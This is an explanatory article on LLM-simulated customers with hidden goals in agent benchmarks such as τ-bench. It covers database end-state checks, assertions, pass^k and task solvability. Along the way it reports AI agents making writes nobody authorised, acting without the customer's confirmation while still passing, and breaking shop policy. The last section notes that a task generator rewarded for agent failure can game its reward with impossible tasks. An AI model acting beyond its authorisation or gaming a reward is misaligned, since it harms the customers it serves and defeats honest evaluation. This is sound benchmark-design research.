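# Simulated users with hidden goals and checkable end states

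## What is a simulated user with a hidden goal?

A simulated user is a program that plays the part of a person talking to an AI system, so that developers can test or train the system without recruiting people. Today the program is usually a large language model. Its instructions give it a character and a goal. For example, it might play a traveller who needs a different flight or a shopper who has the wrong keyboard. The goal is hidden in the sense that the AI system, called the agent, doesn't see these instructions. The agent has to learn what the user wants by asking, and then carry it out by calling tools, which are functions that read or change a company's records. After the conversation, another program compares the records with a stored copy of the correct records to determine whether the agent succeeded.

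Researchers use this arrangement to benchmark agents and to train them. In a benchmark, the agent's score is the share of conversations that succeed. In training, each success or failure is used to adjust the agent's behavior. In both cases, a failure should be the agent's fault, which depends on the simulated customer sticking to its goal and the stored end state being correct.

### One conversation with an online shop

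The best-known benchmark of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The τ (tau) stands for tool-agent-user. The benchmark has two imaginary businesses, an airline and an online shop. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, 7 of which write to the database, and a policy document with the shop's rules. It must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. Before changing an order, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The tools enforce some rules by returning an error, for instance when a payment method does not belong to the customer. The agent has to apply other rules on its own, such as waiting for the yes.

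In one task, the language model playing the customer receives a short text about Yusuf Rossi, postcode 19122. His order has arrived, and he wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with an RGB backlight, he will take one without a backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go.

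The customer first gives the order number and asks about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address, but the customer is not comfortable giving one. The policy lets the agent accept a name and postcode instead. A competent agent would then look up the account, read the order, list the keyboards and thermostats in stock, ask what the customer wants, propose two replacements, wait for the customer to agree, and make a single exchange call covering both items.

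The agent has to exchange both items in a single call. The exchange function accepts only orders whose status is "delivered" and changes that status to "exchange requested", so a second call on the same order returns an error. The policy document warns about this. In the conversation that Yao and colleagues reproduce, the agent (OpenAI's GPT-4o) exchanged one item first despite the warning. The customer, who had no way of knowing the rule, agreed to this, and the second item was never exchanged.

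In such an episode, each of the agent's actions is either a tool call or a message. Ordinary code runs tool calls against the database, so the same call on the same data always has the same result. Messages go to the language model playing the customer, which writes a reply based on its instructions and the conversation so far. Because that reply is partly random, a second run of the task has the same shop, rules and customer, Yusuf Rossi, but different sentences. The episode ends when the simulated user sends an agreed stop signal or the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions.

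The parties, including the program that does the checking, work from different information:

| | Agent | Simulated user | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | No | Yes | No |
| Policy document | Yes | No | No |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | Only the agent's messages, for facts the customer asked for |
| Tool calls and their results | Yes | No | Only their effect on the database |
| Database | Only through tools | No | Final contents |
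| Target state | No | No | Yes |

### The goal is text and the target is data

The hidden goal, which is the text the simulated user acts on, is different from the target state, which is the set of database contents that counts as success. Only the checking program uses the target state. The two are easy to confuse because they belong to the same task and usually have the same author.

Yusuf Rossi's target consists of an order number, the numbers of two items to send back, the numbers of two items to send out, and a credit card to settle the difference in price. It doesn't mention the clicky switches he wants, and his being detail-oriented has no effect on the database. The hidden goal doesn't mention the card, so the agent has to find it in the customer's account. The target also depends on the product catalogue and the policy document. The same goal calls for a different target depending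 on whether the shop has a clicky, full-size keyboard with the backlight in stock.

So an episode can go wrong for two reasons unrelated to the agent. The simulated user may depart from its text, or the target may not match what the text, the catalogue and the rules together imply.

What goes into the text has grown over the years. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, sort the contents of a goal into five kinds. Task objectives are the things to get done (exchange the keyboard), and requirements are conditions attached to them (clicky switches). Preferences cover choices and fallbacks, such as doing without the backlight. The user profile holds facts about the person, and user policies govern conduct, for example that the customer is private and reveals little. They also give the usual set-up a compact form. If C<sub>i−1</sub>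 is the conversation up to the previous turn, the simulated user's next message is

u<sub>i</sub> = U(C<sub>i−1</sub>),

where U is a language model that received the goal once, in its opening instructions. The formula has no term for how much of the goal is already done. The model has to work that out afresh from the transcript at every turn.

### Why a model plays the customer

The alternative is to hire people, as developers of spoken dialogue systems did for years. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes how experts wrote a few versions of a system by hand, tried them on human subjects, and needed many subjects before the differences were meaningful. Each round of improvement was slow and expensive. A language model is cheaper. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 23 cents per conversation for a language model to play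 the shop's customer. In the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the figure was about 6 cents.

Recorded conversations are cheaper still, but they contain no answers to questions that nobody asked at the time. There is also more than one correct thing for an agent to say next, so comparing its words with a transcript penalises good replies that differ from it. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, safety and privacy among the problems with live systems, along with the fact that nobody can rewind the real world and run it again. A simulated shop can be reset instantly to its starting state and the test run again.

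Simulated users are needed most in training, because reinforcement learning takes a large number of attempts. The learner works by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. This method suits conversation because nobody knows the right move at each step, and training only requires recognising a good outcome. Schatzmann and colleagues noted in 2006 that the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues, while one research group was working with some 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states.

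For an agent built on a language model, an attempt is a whole episode, and in τ-bench the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training changes the model's parameters so that the choices made in well-rewarded episodes become more probable. A reward of 1 is much more informative on a task that the agent nearly always fails than on one it nearly always completes. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, accounts for this by training a second network to predict the reward and crediting the agent with the difference between the actual and predicted rewards.

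Group-relative training drops the second network. It runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In the version that Li and colleagues set out, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, attempt i receives the credit

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − μ) / (σ + δ),

where r<sub>i</sub> is its reward, μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success earns roughly +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A lone success among eight would earn about +2.65. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every credit is zero, and comparing the attempts gives the agent nothing to learn from. The method also limits how far the model can move in one update.

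### From agendas to τ³-bench

The earliest statistical user simulators had no goals. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed predicting the user's next action only from the system's last one. Each reply fitted the question before it, but the conversation as a whole often made no sense. In an example from the 2006 survey, a simulated traveller says it is flying from New York and, one question later, that it is going to New York. Later designs, beginning with Scheffler and Young's, therefore gave the simulated user an explicit table of goals.

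*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) turned this into a compact and influential scheme that splits the goal into constraints and requests. For example, the simulated user might want a bar in the centre of town that serves beer, and request its name, address and phone number. From the goal, the program builds an agenda, which is a stack of things still to communicate, and takes its next move from the top. If the dialogue system misrecognises the request and offers a wine bar, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack, so it comes out next. The simulator communicates in coded acts such as "inform: drinks = beer", so it never has to produce a sentence. The goal can change during the conversation, for instance by relaxing a constraint, but only through explicit update rules.

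The dialogue system had no access to the goal, so it had to keep a probability distribution over what the user might mean. Schatzmann and colleagues trained it on 60,000 simulated dialogues, then tested it with 40 people in 160 real dialogues, using only tasks that had a solution.

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 10,438 written dialogues about hotels, trains, restaurants and the like, based on goals written in ordinary prose. People played both parts. One worker received the goal a few lines at a time, and another acted as the clerk and had the database. A typical goal asks for a four-star hotel in the centre of Cambridge with free wifi, for three people and five nights, and then a moderately priced Australasian restaurant nearby, or a British one if there is none. Some goals began with a deliberately impossible request, so that the worker would have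 to fall back on the alternative. The dialogues are in natural language and the goal behind each is known, but a new agent can only study this fixed record, not converse with the user. Mehri and colleagues have since given the goals to language models as instructions for playing the user.

τ-bench, in June 2024, made the conversation live again. A language model now acted the customer from a paragraph of text, which did away with both the hand-built stack and the human worker. Yao and colleagues also gave the agent a policy document to obey and tools that change the database, and they moved the verdict from the conversation to the database it leaves behind. Since the same task could now run any number of times with different wording, they added a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task.

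τ²-bench followed in June 2025. Its new domain is technical support for mobile phones, where the simulated customer has tools of its own and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a mock handset. Barres and colleagues replaced handwritten tasks in this domain with a program that combines small faults into larger ones, and success there means that certain conditions hold at the end, such as a working connection. They also gave some of the customers a persona, from an office administrator at ease with a phone to a retired librarian whom technical terms fluster.

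In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which has two main additions. The first, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents instead of fitting in one. The agent must search these documents even to discover some of its own tools. Part of the customer's behaviour now follows conditional rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The second addition is speech. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the simulated caller has an accent and background noise, and may talk over the agent. Sierra's announcement of *τ³-Bench* also lists repairs to the older airline, shop and telecom tasks. These fix problems such as wrong expected actions and ambiguities, many of which outside auditors had found.

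## How is the end of a conversation checked against the hidden goal?

The checking program never reads the hidden goal, so the task writer has to translate it into data beforehand. In τ-bench, the writer records the calls a correct agent would make to change the database. If the customer also asks for information, the writer adds the facts the agent must pass on. Running the recorded calls on the starting database produces the target state, and an episode succeeds if it ends in an equivalent state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which looks for ways to make such benchmarks broader and harder, calls this method final-state evaluation.

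### Two conditions, multiplied

Yao and colleagues define the reward for an episode as

r = r<sub>action</sub> × r<sub>output</sub>,

where each factor is either 0 or 1. The program computes it in four steps:

1. When the episode ends, it takes the database as the conversation has left it.
2. It compares this database with the target. If the two are identical, r<sub>action</sub> is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
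3. It searches the agent's messages to the customer for each required fact, which the author has stored as a short string of characters. If all the strings occur somewhere, r<sub>output</sub> is 1. Many goals contain no question, and then there is nothing to search for and the factor is 1 from the start.
4. It multiplies the two.

There is no partial credit. An agent that makes four of five changes correctly earns the same 0 as one that makes none.

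Such a strict comparison only makes sense if the task has exactly one right ending, so the hidden goal has to specify every choice that the database will record. Yao and colleagues give the example of payment. If the goal doesn't specify how the customer wants to pay, the simulated user may choose a credit card in one run and another method in the next. An agent that follows the user's instructions perfectly in both runs would then fail one of them.

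### Mei Davis and the water bottle

Yao and colleagues illustrate the rule with a task in which the user is Mei Davis, postcode 80217, whose order from the online shop has arrived. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is instructed to mention the return and the exchange together. If she can do only one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very brief.

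Mei can indeed have only one. The rule that tripped up Yusuf Rossi's agent also covers returns, so the shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order. Mei doesn't know this either. Her preference about money looks like a fallback, but because of this limit it determines the outcome of the whole task.

Her text doesn't give the two amounts either. The agent can find the first in the order, which shows that the bottle cost $54.04, so returning it saves her that much. To get the second, it has to look up the cheapest pet bed and the cheapest office chair and subtract their prices from what she paid, which gives $41.64. Returning the bottle saves her $12.40 more.

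The answer key contains one write, a return of item 2366567022 from order #W2890441, with the refund going to the credit card in Mei's account. It also contains two strings, "54.04" and "41.64".

In a conversation that passes, Mei might ask for the return and the exchange in one short message. The agent identifies her by her name and postcode, reads the order, and looks up the beds and chairs. It explains that the shop can do only one, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Mei picks the return. The agent repeats the details, waits for her to confirm, and makes the call. The database matches the target and both strings are in the agent's messages, so the reward is 1 × 1 = 1.

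Suppose the agent takes her requests one at a time and starts with the exchange. It finds the cheapest bed and chair and reports a saving of $41.64. Mei has no reason to object, so she agrees and the exchange goes through. When the agent then tries to return the bottle, the shop's software rejects the request, and the agent apologises that it cannot refund the $54.04. Both strings have occurred, so r<sub>output</sub> is 1. But the order is marked for an exchange, while the target has a return, so the reward is 0 × 1 = 0.

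An agent can also fail when the final database is correct. Suppose it correctly tells Mei that she can do only one thing and that the return is the better deal at $54.04, gets her yes, and refunds the bottle to the right card, but never mentions what the exchange would have saved. The reward is 1 × 0 = 0, which is fair because Mei wanted to know both figures.

The search for strings is literal, so an agent fails if it rounds the second saving to "about $42" or gives only the sum of the two savings, $95.68. But "54.04" counts even if the agent mentions it only as the price of the bottle and never explains that it is also the saving.

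*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real run of this task. Mishra and colleagues read τ-bench conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, and sorted the errors by cause. In this run, the agent tried to exchange the chair and the pet bed when the order no longer had the status "delivered". They correctly class this as a violation of the shop's policy, but a call that the software refuses doesn't change the database. If the agent has already returned the bottle and refunded the right card, the database still matches the target after the forbidden attempt, and the score depends only on whether the agent has mentioned the two amounts.

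### Why only the writes count

*SABER* (2025), a study of where τ-bench agents go wrong, divides their actions into mutating ones, which change the stored data, and non-mutating ones, which gather information. Only mutating actions can affect r<sub>action</sub>. Reading Mei's order five times instead of once, or looking at every chair in the catalogue instead of only the cheap ones, doesn't alter any record. The agent's messages don't either, because the shop's database doesn't store the conversation.

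The method is usable with a language model as the customer because the same decisions lead to the same records, however much the sentences vary between runs. Wording and lookups still matter indirectly. A muddled explanation can lead the customer to agree to the wrong thing, which causes a wrong write, and every needless lookup uses one of the agent's 30 actions.

The program compares the whole database, not just the order in question, so any extra change that remains at the end counts. If the agent returned the bottle correctly but also updated Mei's address without being asked, the episode would fail. If it then changed the address back, the update wouldn't affect the result. Returns and exchanges can't be undone this way.

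Checking only the end state misses some real faults. Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a good episode without being sufficient. Their example is an agent that issues the return without first getting an explicit yes. The policy forbids this, but the resulting database is the same as if Mei had agreed. *A Matter of TASTE* adds that a single yes-or-no check on the end state also overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. An agent that is curt with a sad customer, or that takes 25 steps where 8 would do, still gets full marks if the end state is correct.

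Exact comparison also requires that equally correct runs produce identical records. Returns in the shop meet this requirement because the agent fills in only identifiers (an order, a list of items and a payment method). If a system gives each new ticket a random number or lets the agent type a note, two correct runs will hardly ever produce identical databases. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system for generating training tasks, therefore compares changes instead of absolute states. It works out what the agent and the reference solution each changed from the starting state, and requires the agent's changes to include all the mandatory ones. Additional valid operations are allowed. When it compares tool calls, it accepts independent calls in any order, allows extra searches and ignores free-text fields. This prevents many unfair failures, but somebody has to decide which additions are harmless,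 which isn't necessary when the databases must be identical.

### The checks that τ²-bench added

Barres and colleagues kept both of the original checks in τ²-bench and added three:

- A status assertion is a small function that tests one condition on the final state, for example that the customer's phone shows its service as "connected".
- Action matching goes through the calls in the recorded solution and tests whether each of them occurs somewhere in the episode.
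- A natural-language assertion is a sentence about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", which must be true of it.

Ordinary code can check the first two. The third requires reading, which another language model does in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the benchmark.

Each task specifies which checks apply to it. In the telecom domain, Barres and colleagues use only status assertions. The simulated customer has 30 tools, half of which change something on the phone, so the phone can end up in many different states, a good number of which satisfy the customer. According to Inspect Evals, airline tasks combine required calls, required information and goals in natural language, while retail tasks use only the first two. Most tasks in the newer banking domain use a database comparison, and the rest check that the agent performed the required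 actions. Inspect Evals also lists required calls for telecom, where the original paper has only assertions. This difference seems to have little effect on the results. With GPT-5 as the agent, the telecom success rate is 93.9% in the Inspect Evals implementation and 95.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

Unlike the other checks, action matching looks at the steps the agent took rather than the result. This is useful when a required step doesn't change the database. However, an agent that reaches the same result another way fails. And because the recorded calls only have to appear somewhere, an agent can also make any number of damaging calls and still pass, unless a second check applies.

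Other benchmarks don't require the agent to follow a set route. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business cases, such as insurance claims and late deliveries, and compares the final records with a stored correct version in every case, regardless of the sequence of reads and writes. When the records don't match, the program reports which fields differ, which makes it easier to find out why the agent failed. Only 30 of the cases add a yes-or-no question in natural language about the agent's final reply. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses natural-language assertions in only seven tasks, and counts an attempt as successful only if every check that applies to it passes. Both benchmarks use code for nearly all of the judging and add a judgement about language only for things the records don't show.

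### Exact match or assertions?

Suppose Mei's task used a status assertion that the bottle must be marked for return, instead of a target database. An agent that returned the bottle but also changed her address would pass. So would one that sent the refund to the wrong place, unless the task had another assertion about the card. An exact match with a target database also catches mistakes that the task writer did not foresee and so wrote no assertion for.

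In the telecom domain, an exact match would be the weaker check because it can reject correct solutions. For example, either of two settings on a phone might restore the connection, while the recorded solution changes only one of them. An agent that guides the customer to the other setting has solved the problem. The assertion "service is connected" accepts this, but an exact match would reject it. An exact match would also reject any phone on which the customer had changed an unrelated setting while following instructions.

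| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Valid outcomes it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact database match | Any wrong, missing or extra change that is still there at the end | Acting without consent; refused calls; changes later undone | Every acceptable ending except the recorded one |
| Status assertions | Failure of a condition on the author's list | Extra changes that no assertion mentions | Endings that break a condition drawn too narrowly |
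| Action matching | Required steps left out, including those that leave no trace | Harmful extra calls | Other routes to the same result |
| Required strings | A fact left out | False statements made alongside the right one | The same fact in another form, such as a rounded amount |
| Natural-language assertions | Failures of explanation or conduct | Whatever the judging model overlooks | Good conduct that the judging model misreads |

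Assertions can miss changes that nobody asked for, which matters more the more often agents make them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often this happens on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The agent gets one written request, and there is no simulated user. For each task, the benchmark lists the conditions that the final state must meet, which work like assertions, and separately lists the writes that the request authorises. A typical trap is a request to reply to a customer's email about an outage when a linked internal ticket exists. Many agents send the reply and also comment on the ticket.

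Eleven models attempted every task, for a total of 2,211 runs, and met the final conditions in 89.2% of them. In 12.8% of those successful runs, the agent had also made an unauthorised write. This figure includes runs of 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "the" email from Alice when there are two. In these tasks the agent should ask for clarification, and the list of final conditions is empty, so every run meets it automatically. Without these tasks the share is 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how many successful runs include an unauthorised write when there are conditions to check.

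The errors, four in a hundred, are not spread evenly over the models. Over the whole set, DeepSeek V3.2 met the final conditions in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, so a table of success rates would show them as nearly equal. But DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of its runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

An exact match would also fail most of these runs, because a stray comment on a ticket makes the database differ from the expected one. The list of authorised writes is stricter than an exact match because the program checks every successful write, so a change counts against the agent even if the agent later reverses it. But the list is also more lenient, because it can allow minor bookkeeping that a correct agent may or may not do. Combining conditions on what must be true with limits on what may change gets most of the benefits of both methods. It also doubles the author's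 work, because each task must specify the permitted changes as well as the required result.

None of these checks helps if the task writer recorded the wrong answer. When the right answer is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing will match the target.

An exact match is the better default for a shop or a bank, where a goal can determine one correct end state and any unintended change to a customer's records is an error. Assertions suit repairs, where the customer cares whether the phone works, not which switch the agent had them press.

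### Repeated attempts: pass^k and pass@k

A single reward is weak evidence of how dependable an agent is, so researchers run each task several times and commonly summarise the results in one of two ways.

pass@k, read "pass at k", is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can run tests on k candidate programs and keep one that works. A customer-service agent gets no such choice, since a wrong refund has already gone out. The more useful figure there is pass^k, read "pass hat k", which requires all k attempts to succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in the benchmark. When k is 1 they are the same number, the ordinary success rate.

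To estimate them, run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. Then

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The second is the share that contain only failures.

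Suppose 6 of 8 attempts at a task succeed. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two attempts failed, so every group of four includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 1.

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate by counting groups is unbiased. Raising the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.32, overstates the true value on average. This is because a lucky run of successes raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

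Because pass^k is calculated for each task before being averaged across tasks, it can distinguish agents that have the same success rate. If one agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at every task, and another always succeeds at three quarters of the tasks and never at the rest, both have a success rate of 0.75. On pass^4 the first gets 0.21 and the second 0.75, while on pass@4 the first gets 1 and the second stays at 0.75. A business could deploy the second agent if it knew which tasks the agent can do, whereas the first is erratic on every task.

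Real agents fall in between. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the shop's tasks in 2024, its success rate was about 61% and its pass^8 about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it completed some tasks nearly every time, but on a larger number its results varied or it usually failed. In early 2026, Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, with lower scores, in their simulated bank. The best combination of model and search method succeeded in 25.5% of attempts, and no combination exceeded 13.4% on pass^4.

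The pass^k measure is meant to show how dependable the agent is, but everything that varies between attempts affects it, including the simulated user's behaviour. The user's mistakes lower the score more as k increases. If the user spoils one conversation in ten through no fault of the agent, a flawless agent will have a success rate of 0.9, a pass^4 of about 0.66 and a pass^8 of about 0.43.

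## Why does a reachable target state make a test fair to the agent?

When an episode earns a reward of 0, either the agent made a mistake or no agent could have earned a 1. The failure is certainly the agent's own only if four premises hold:

1. Some course of action that the policy document permits leads to the target state.
2. The hidden goal and the policy document together allow no other outcome.
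3. The simulated user will supply every fact that the agent needs and cannot look up.
4. The simulated user keeps to its goal until the end of the conversation.

If all four hold, an agent that asks the right questions, obeys the rules and does what the customer wants will reach the target state, however the customer phrases things. An agent that ends in any other state has made a mistake of its own. A customer who is terse, anxious or slow to volunteer information makes the target harder to reach, but the agent can still reach it.

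Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set a slightly stronger requirement: a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. The four premises ensure that an agent with the ability can solve the task. The "only if" also requires an agent without the ability to fail, which causes trouble in tasks where the agent ought to refuse.

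### How each premise can fail

A person or program has to reach the target at least once to show that a path to it exists. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a curated version of the airline benchmark, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the discarded tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the requested action impossible, so the agent will fail even if the customer is clear, truthful and patient.

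The policy must also permit the path to the target state. The airline's software does not check whether a cancellation meets the airline's rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket that the policy forbids it to cancel. If a task's answer key requires such a cancellation, the agent can reach the target only by breaking the rules. Princeton discarded tasks of this kind.

The outcome has to be unique because otherwise an agent can fail the test while doing exactly what the user asks. If the instruction for Mei Davis didn't include her preference for whichever option saves her more money, two end states would be legitimate, one with the water bottle returned and one with the pet bed and the office chair exchanged. The shop would still allow her only one of them, so a good agent would ask her to choose. The model playing her may usually choose the return, since she is still in debt, but the instruction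 wouldn't require it to. If it chose the exchange in half the runs, an agent that did exactly what she asked would have a success rate of 0.5 and a pass^4 of about 0.06.

To find flawed instructions in the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had reviewers run a simulation of each task and step in whenever a passing mistake by either model would have ended the conversation early. The reviewers then looked for instructions that gave too little detail, gave too much or allowed more than one solution. If two outcomes are acceptable, the task's author can also record both in the answer key. Zhu and colleagues recommend including every state that a successful agent could reach.

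The author of a task can easily overlook the facts that the customer has to supply, because the author knows them all. In one of the airline tasks, Sophia Silva wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May, on the same flight that she took on 10 May. She doesn't know the flight number, but the agent can find it in her earlier reservation. The policy, however, says that the agent must get her user ID from her. If the author forgot to put the ID in her text, the flight would still exist and her wishes would still determine one booking, but she couldn't give the agent the ID. Her instructions forbid her to make anything up, so she could only reply that she doesn't know it, or end the conversation with a marker that means "out of scope". An author can prevent this by tracing every value in the recorded calls back to the customer's text, the database or the policy document.

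For a test to be fair, the customer must both know the facts the agent needs and be willing to give them. Yusuf Rossi refuses to give his email address, but the shop also accepts a name and postcode, so his test is fair. If his instructions told him to withhold those too, no agent could serve him. The retired librarian in the telecom tasks shares information only when the agent specifically asks for it. This makes her difficult, but her test is still fair because any agent can ask.

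The customer can also spoil an otherwise sound task. Barres and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which the agent asks a customer to confirm a change to a pending order. The customer confirms but sends the signal that ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to make the change.

When a language model plays the customer, nobody can rule this out beforehand, because the model's replies vary from run to run. Researchers can only measure how often it happens. *EAU* (2026), a system for training agents, by contrast has a customer with explicit rules that set its reply for each state of the conversation, so an author can test its behaviour in advance. Because this customer is less natural to talk to, EAU uses it for only some replies and leaves the rest to a language model, so the same uncertainty applies to those.

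### Establishing solvability by trial

For each task in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues drafted an instruction, had an agent attempt the task, read the conversation and reworded the instruction wherever it was ambiguous. They ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times.

Because these runs involve a live simulated customer, a success shows that the target is reachable and that, at least once, the customer supplied the necessary facts and kept to the goal for long enough. It doesn't quite show that the path was permitted, since the agent may have acted without waiting for the customer to confirm.

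Failures are harder to interpret. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task, it will fail 40 times in a row only about 1.5% of the time. If its chance is 5%, this happens about 13% of the time, and if its chance is 2%, about 45%. So 40 failures could mean the task is impossible, or that it is fair but very hard for the agent used in the trials. Somebody has to read the task to find out which. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking at outliers in both directions, because an easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and success only on the hard tasks may mean there is a shortcut.

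Trials also expose only the ambiguities that the trial agent encounters. An agent that always recommended the return to Mei Davis might get her consent 40 times out of 40, and the author would never notice that her preference was missing. The omission would first count against a later agent that asked her to choose.

### Breaking a phone and repairing it

In the telecom part of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues build solvability into the tasks from the start. A program assembles each task from small faults, and each fault comes with three sets of functions:

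- Initialisation functions create the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions repair it. They must be tools that the agent or the customer actually has.
- Assertion functions supply the status assertions, such as "service is connected".

The program sorts the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that exclude one another or are alternatives in the same group. It then picks at most one fault from each group and strings their functions together. This yields 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114, each with two to nine faults.

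Before accepting a task, the program runs the initialisation functions and then the solution functions, and checks that all the assertions hold. It also checks that the task remains unsolved until every solution function has run.

One of the tasks concerns John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for the past few hours. The initialisation turns airplane mode on and loosens the SIM card. The recorded solution has two calls, both of which the customer has to make on his phone: switch airplane mode off, then take out the SIM card and put it back. Replaying the task gives the following states:

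| Calls applied | Airplane mode | SIM card | Service | Is "connected" true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation only | On | Not recognised | None | No |
| Airplane mode switched off | Off | Not recognised | None | No |
| SIM card reinserted | Off | Working | Full signal | Yes |

The last row proves that a path to the target exists. The two rows above it prove that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing or by stopping after the more obvious repair. John's instruction tells him to express mild frustration if the first suggestion doesn't work. Because there are two faults, the first suggestion is bound to fall short, and the agent has to deal with an annoyed customer while it keeps looking. This is fair because the replay has shown that there is something left to find.

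Testing the task after each call proves that the last step is necessary, but not that the earlier ones are. If the recorded solution began with a pointless step, the test would miss it, because the phone would stay broken until the last step anyway. The design makes this unlikely, since each repair fixes a fault that the program has just introduced.

The replayed solution makes low scores easier to interpret. When Barres and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in 2025, both came close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The recorded solutions worked, which ruled out the broken tasks a reader might have suspected in a handwritten benchmark. The cause had to lie with the agent or in its conversation with the customer. To separate the two, they also tested the agents without a customer, giving them a written description of the problem and direct control of the phone. Compared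 with that setup, working through a customer lowered the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. That loss combines the agents' trouble in guiding another person with any mistakes the simulated customer made.

GPT-5's success rate of about 95% in this domain is stronger evidence of fairness than the replay alone. A task the agent always fails adds nothing to the average, so GPT-5 must have completed at least about 95% of the tasks at least once in live conversation.

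*A Matter of TASTE*, by Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), also changes the usual order of work by starting with the tool calls. Most authors write a scenario first and then look for the tool calls that would resolve it. Starting with the calls gives the author a candidate path before the customer has a goal. The hard part is then writing a goal that leads to this outcome and no other.

### What a replay cannot prove

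A replay shows that the target is reachable, but not that the customer will supply the facts or keep to the goal. It involves no conversation, and the program that performs it already has every name, number and date, so it cannot detect that the customer lacks one of them or will hang up too early. For example, if an author deleted Sophia Silva's user ID from her text, the recorded booking would still replay successfully because it already contains the ID.

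A successful replay also doesn't show that the outcome is unique. Without Mei's preference, both the return and the exchange would still replay successfully. This matters less in the telecom tasks, because their assertions pass for any final state in which the phone works.

A replay also can't show whether the rules permit the recorded path, except where the software enforces them. One remedy is to write the rules as a second program that works out the right answer. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks based on written policies, identifies errors shared by the generation of the reference answer and its replay. If both rest on the same misreading of a rule, they will match, and an agent that reads the rule correctly will fail.

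Even so, many benchmarks would benefit from a replay. Zhu and colleagues put an automatic solver on their checklist, and found none in several of the well-known benchmarks they assessed. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating checking programs, replayed the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Of 66 solutions, 22 failed the benchmark's own tests and another 10 produced no verdict. The same solutions may well work outside the setup used for *Veritas*, but an agent tested in that setup would have failed too, so the replay has to take place in the same environment as the test.

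### Users designed to make the agent fail

A proof that the target is reachable matters most when a program generates the users and earns a reward whenever the agent fails. The program can earn that reward most easily by generating an impossible request, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and setting the refund as the target. Every agent fails, so the test doesn't measure anything about them, and group-relative training has no differences in reward to learn from.

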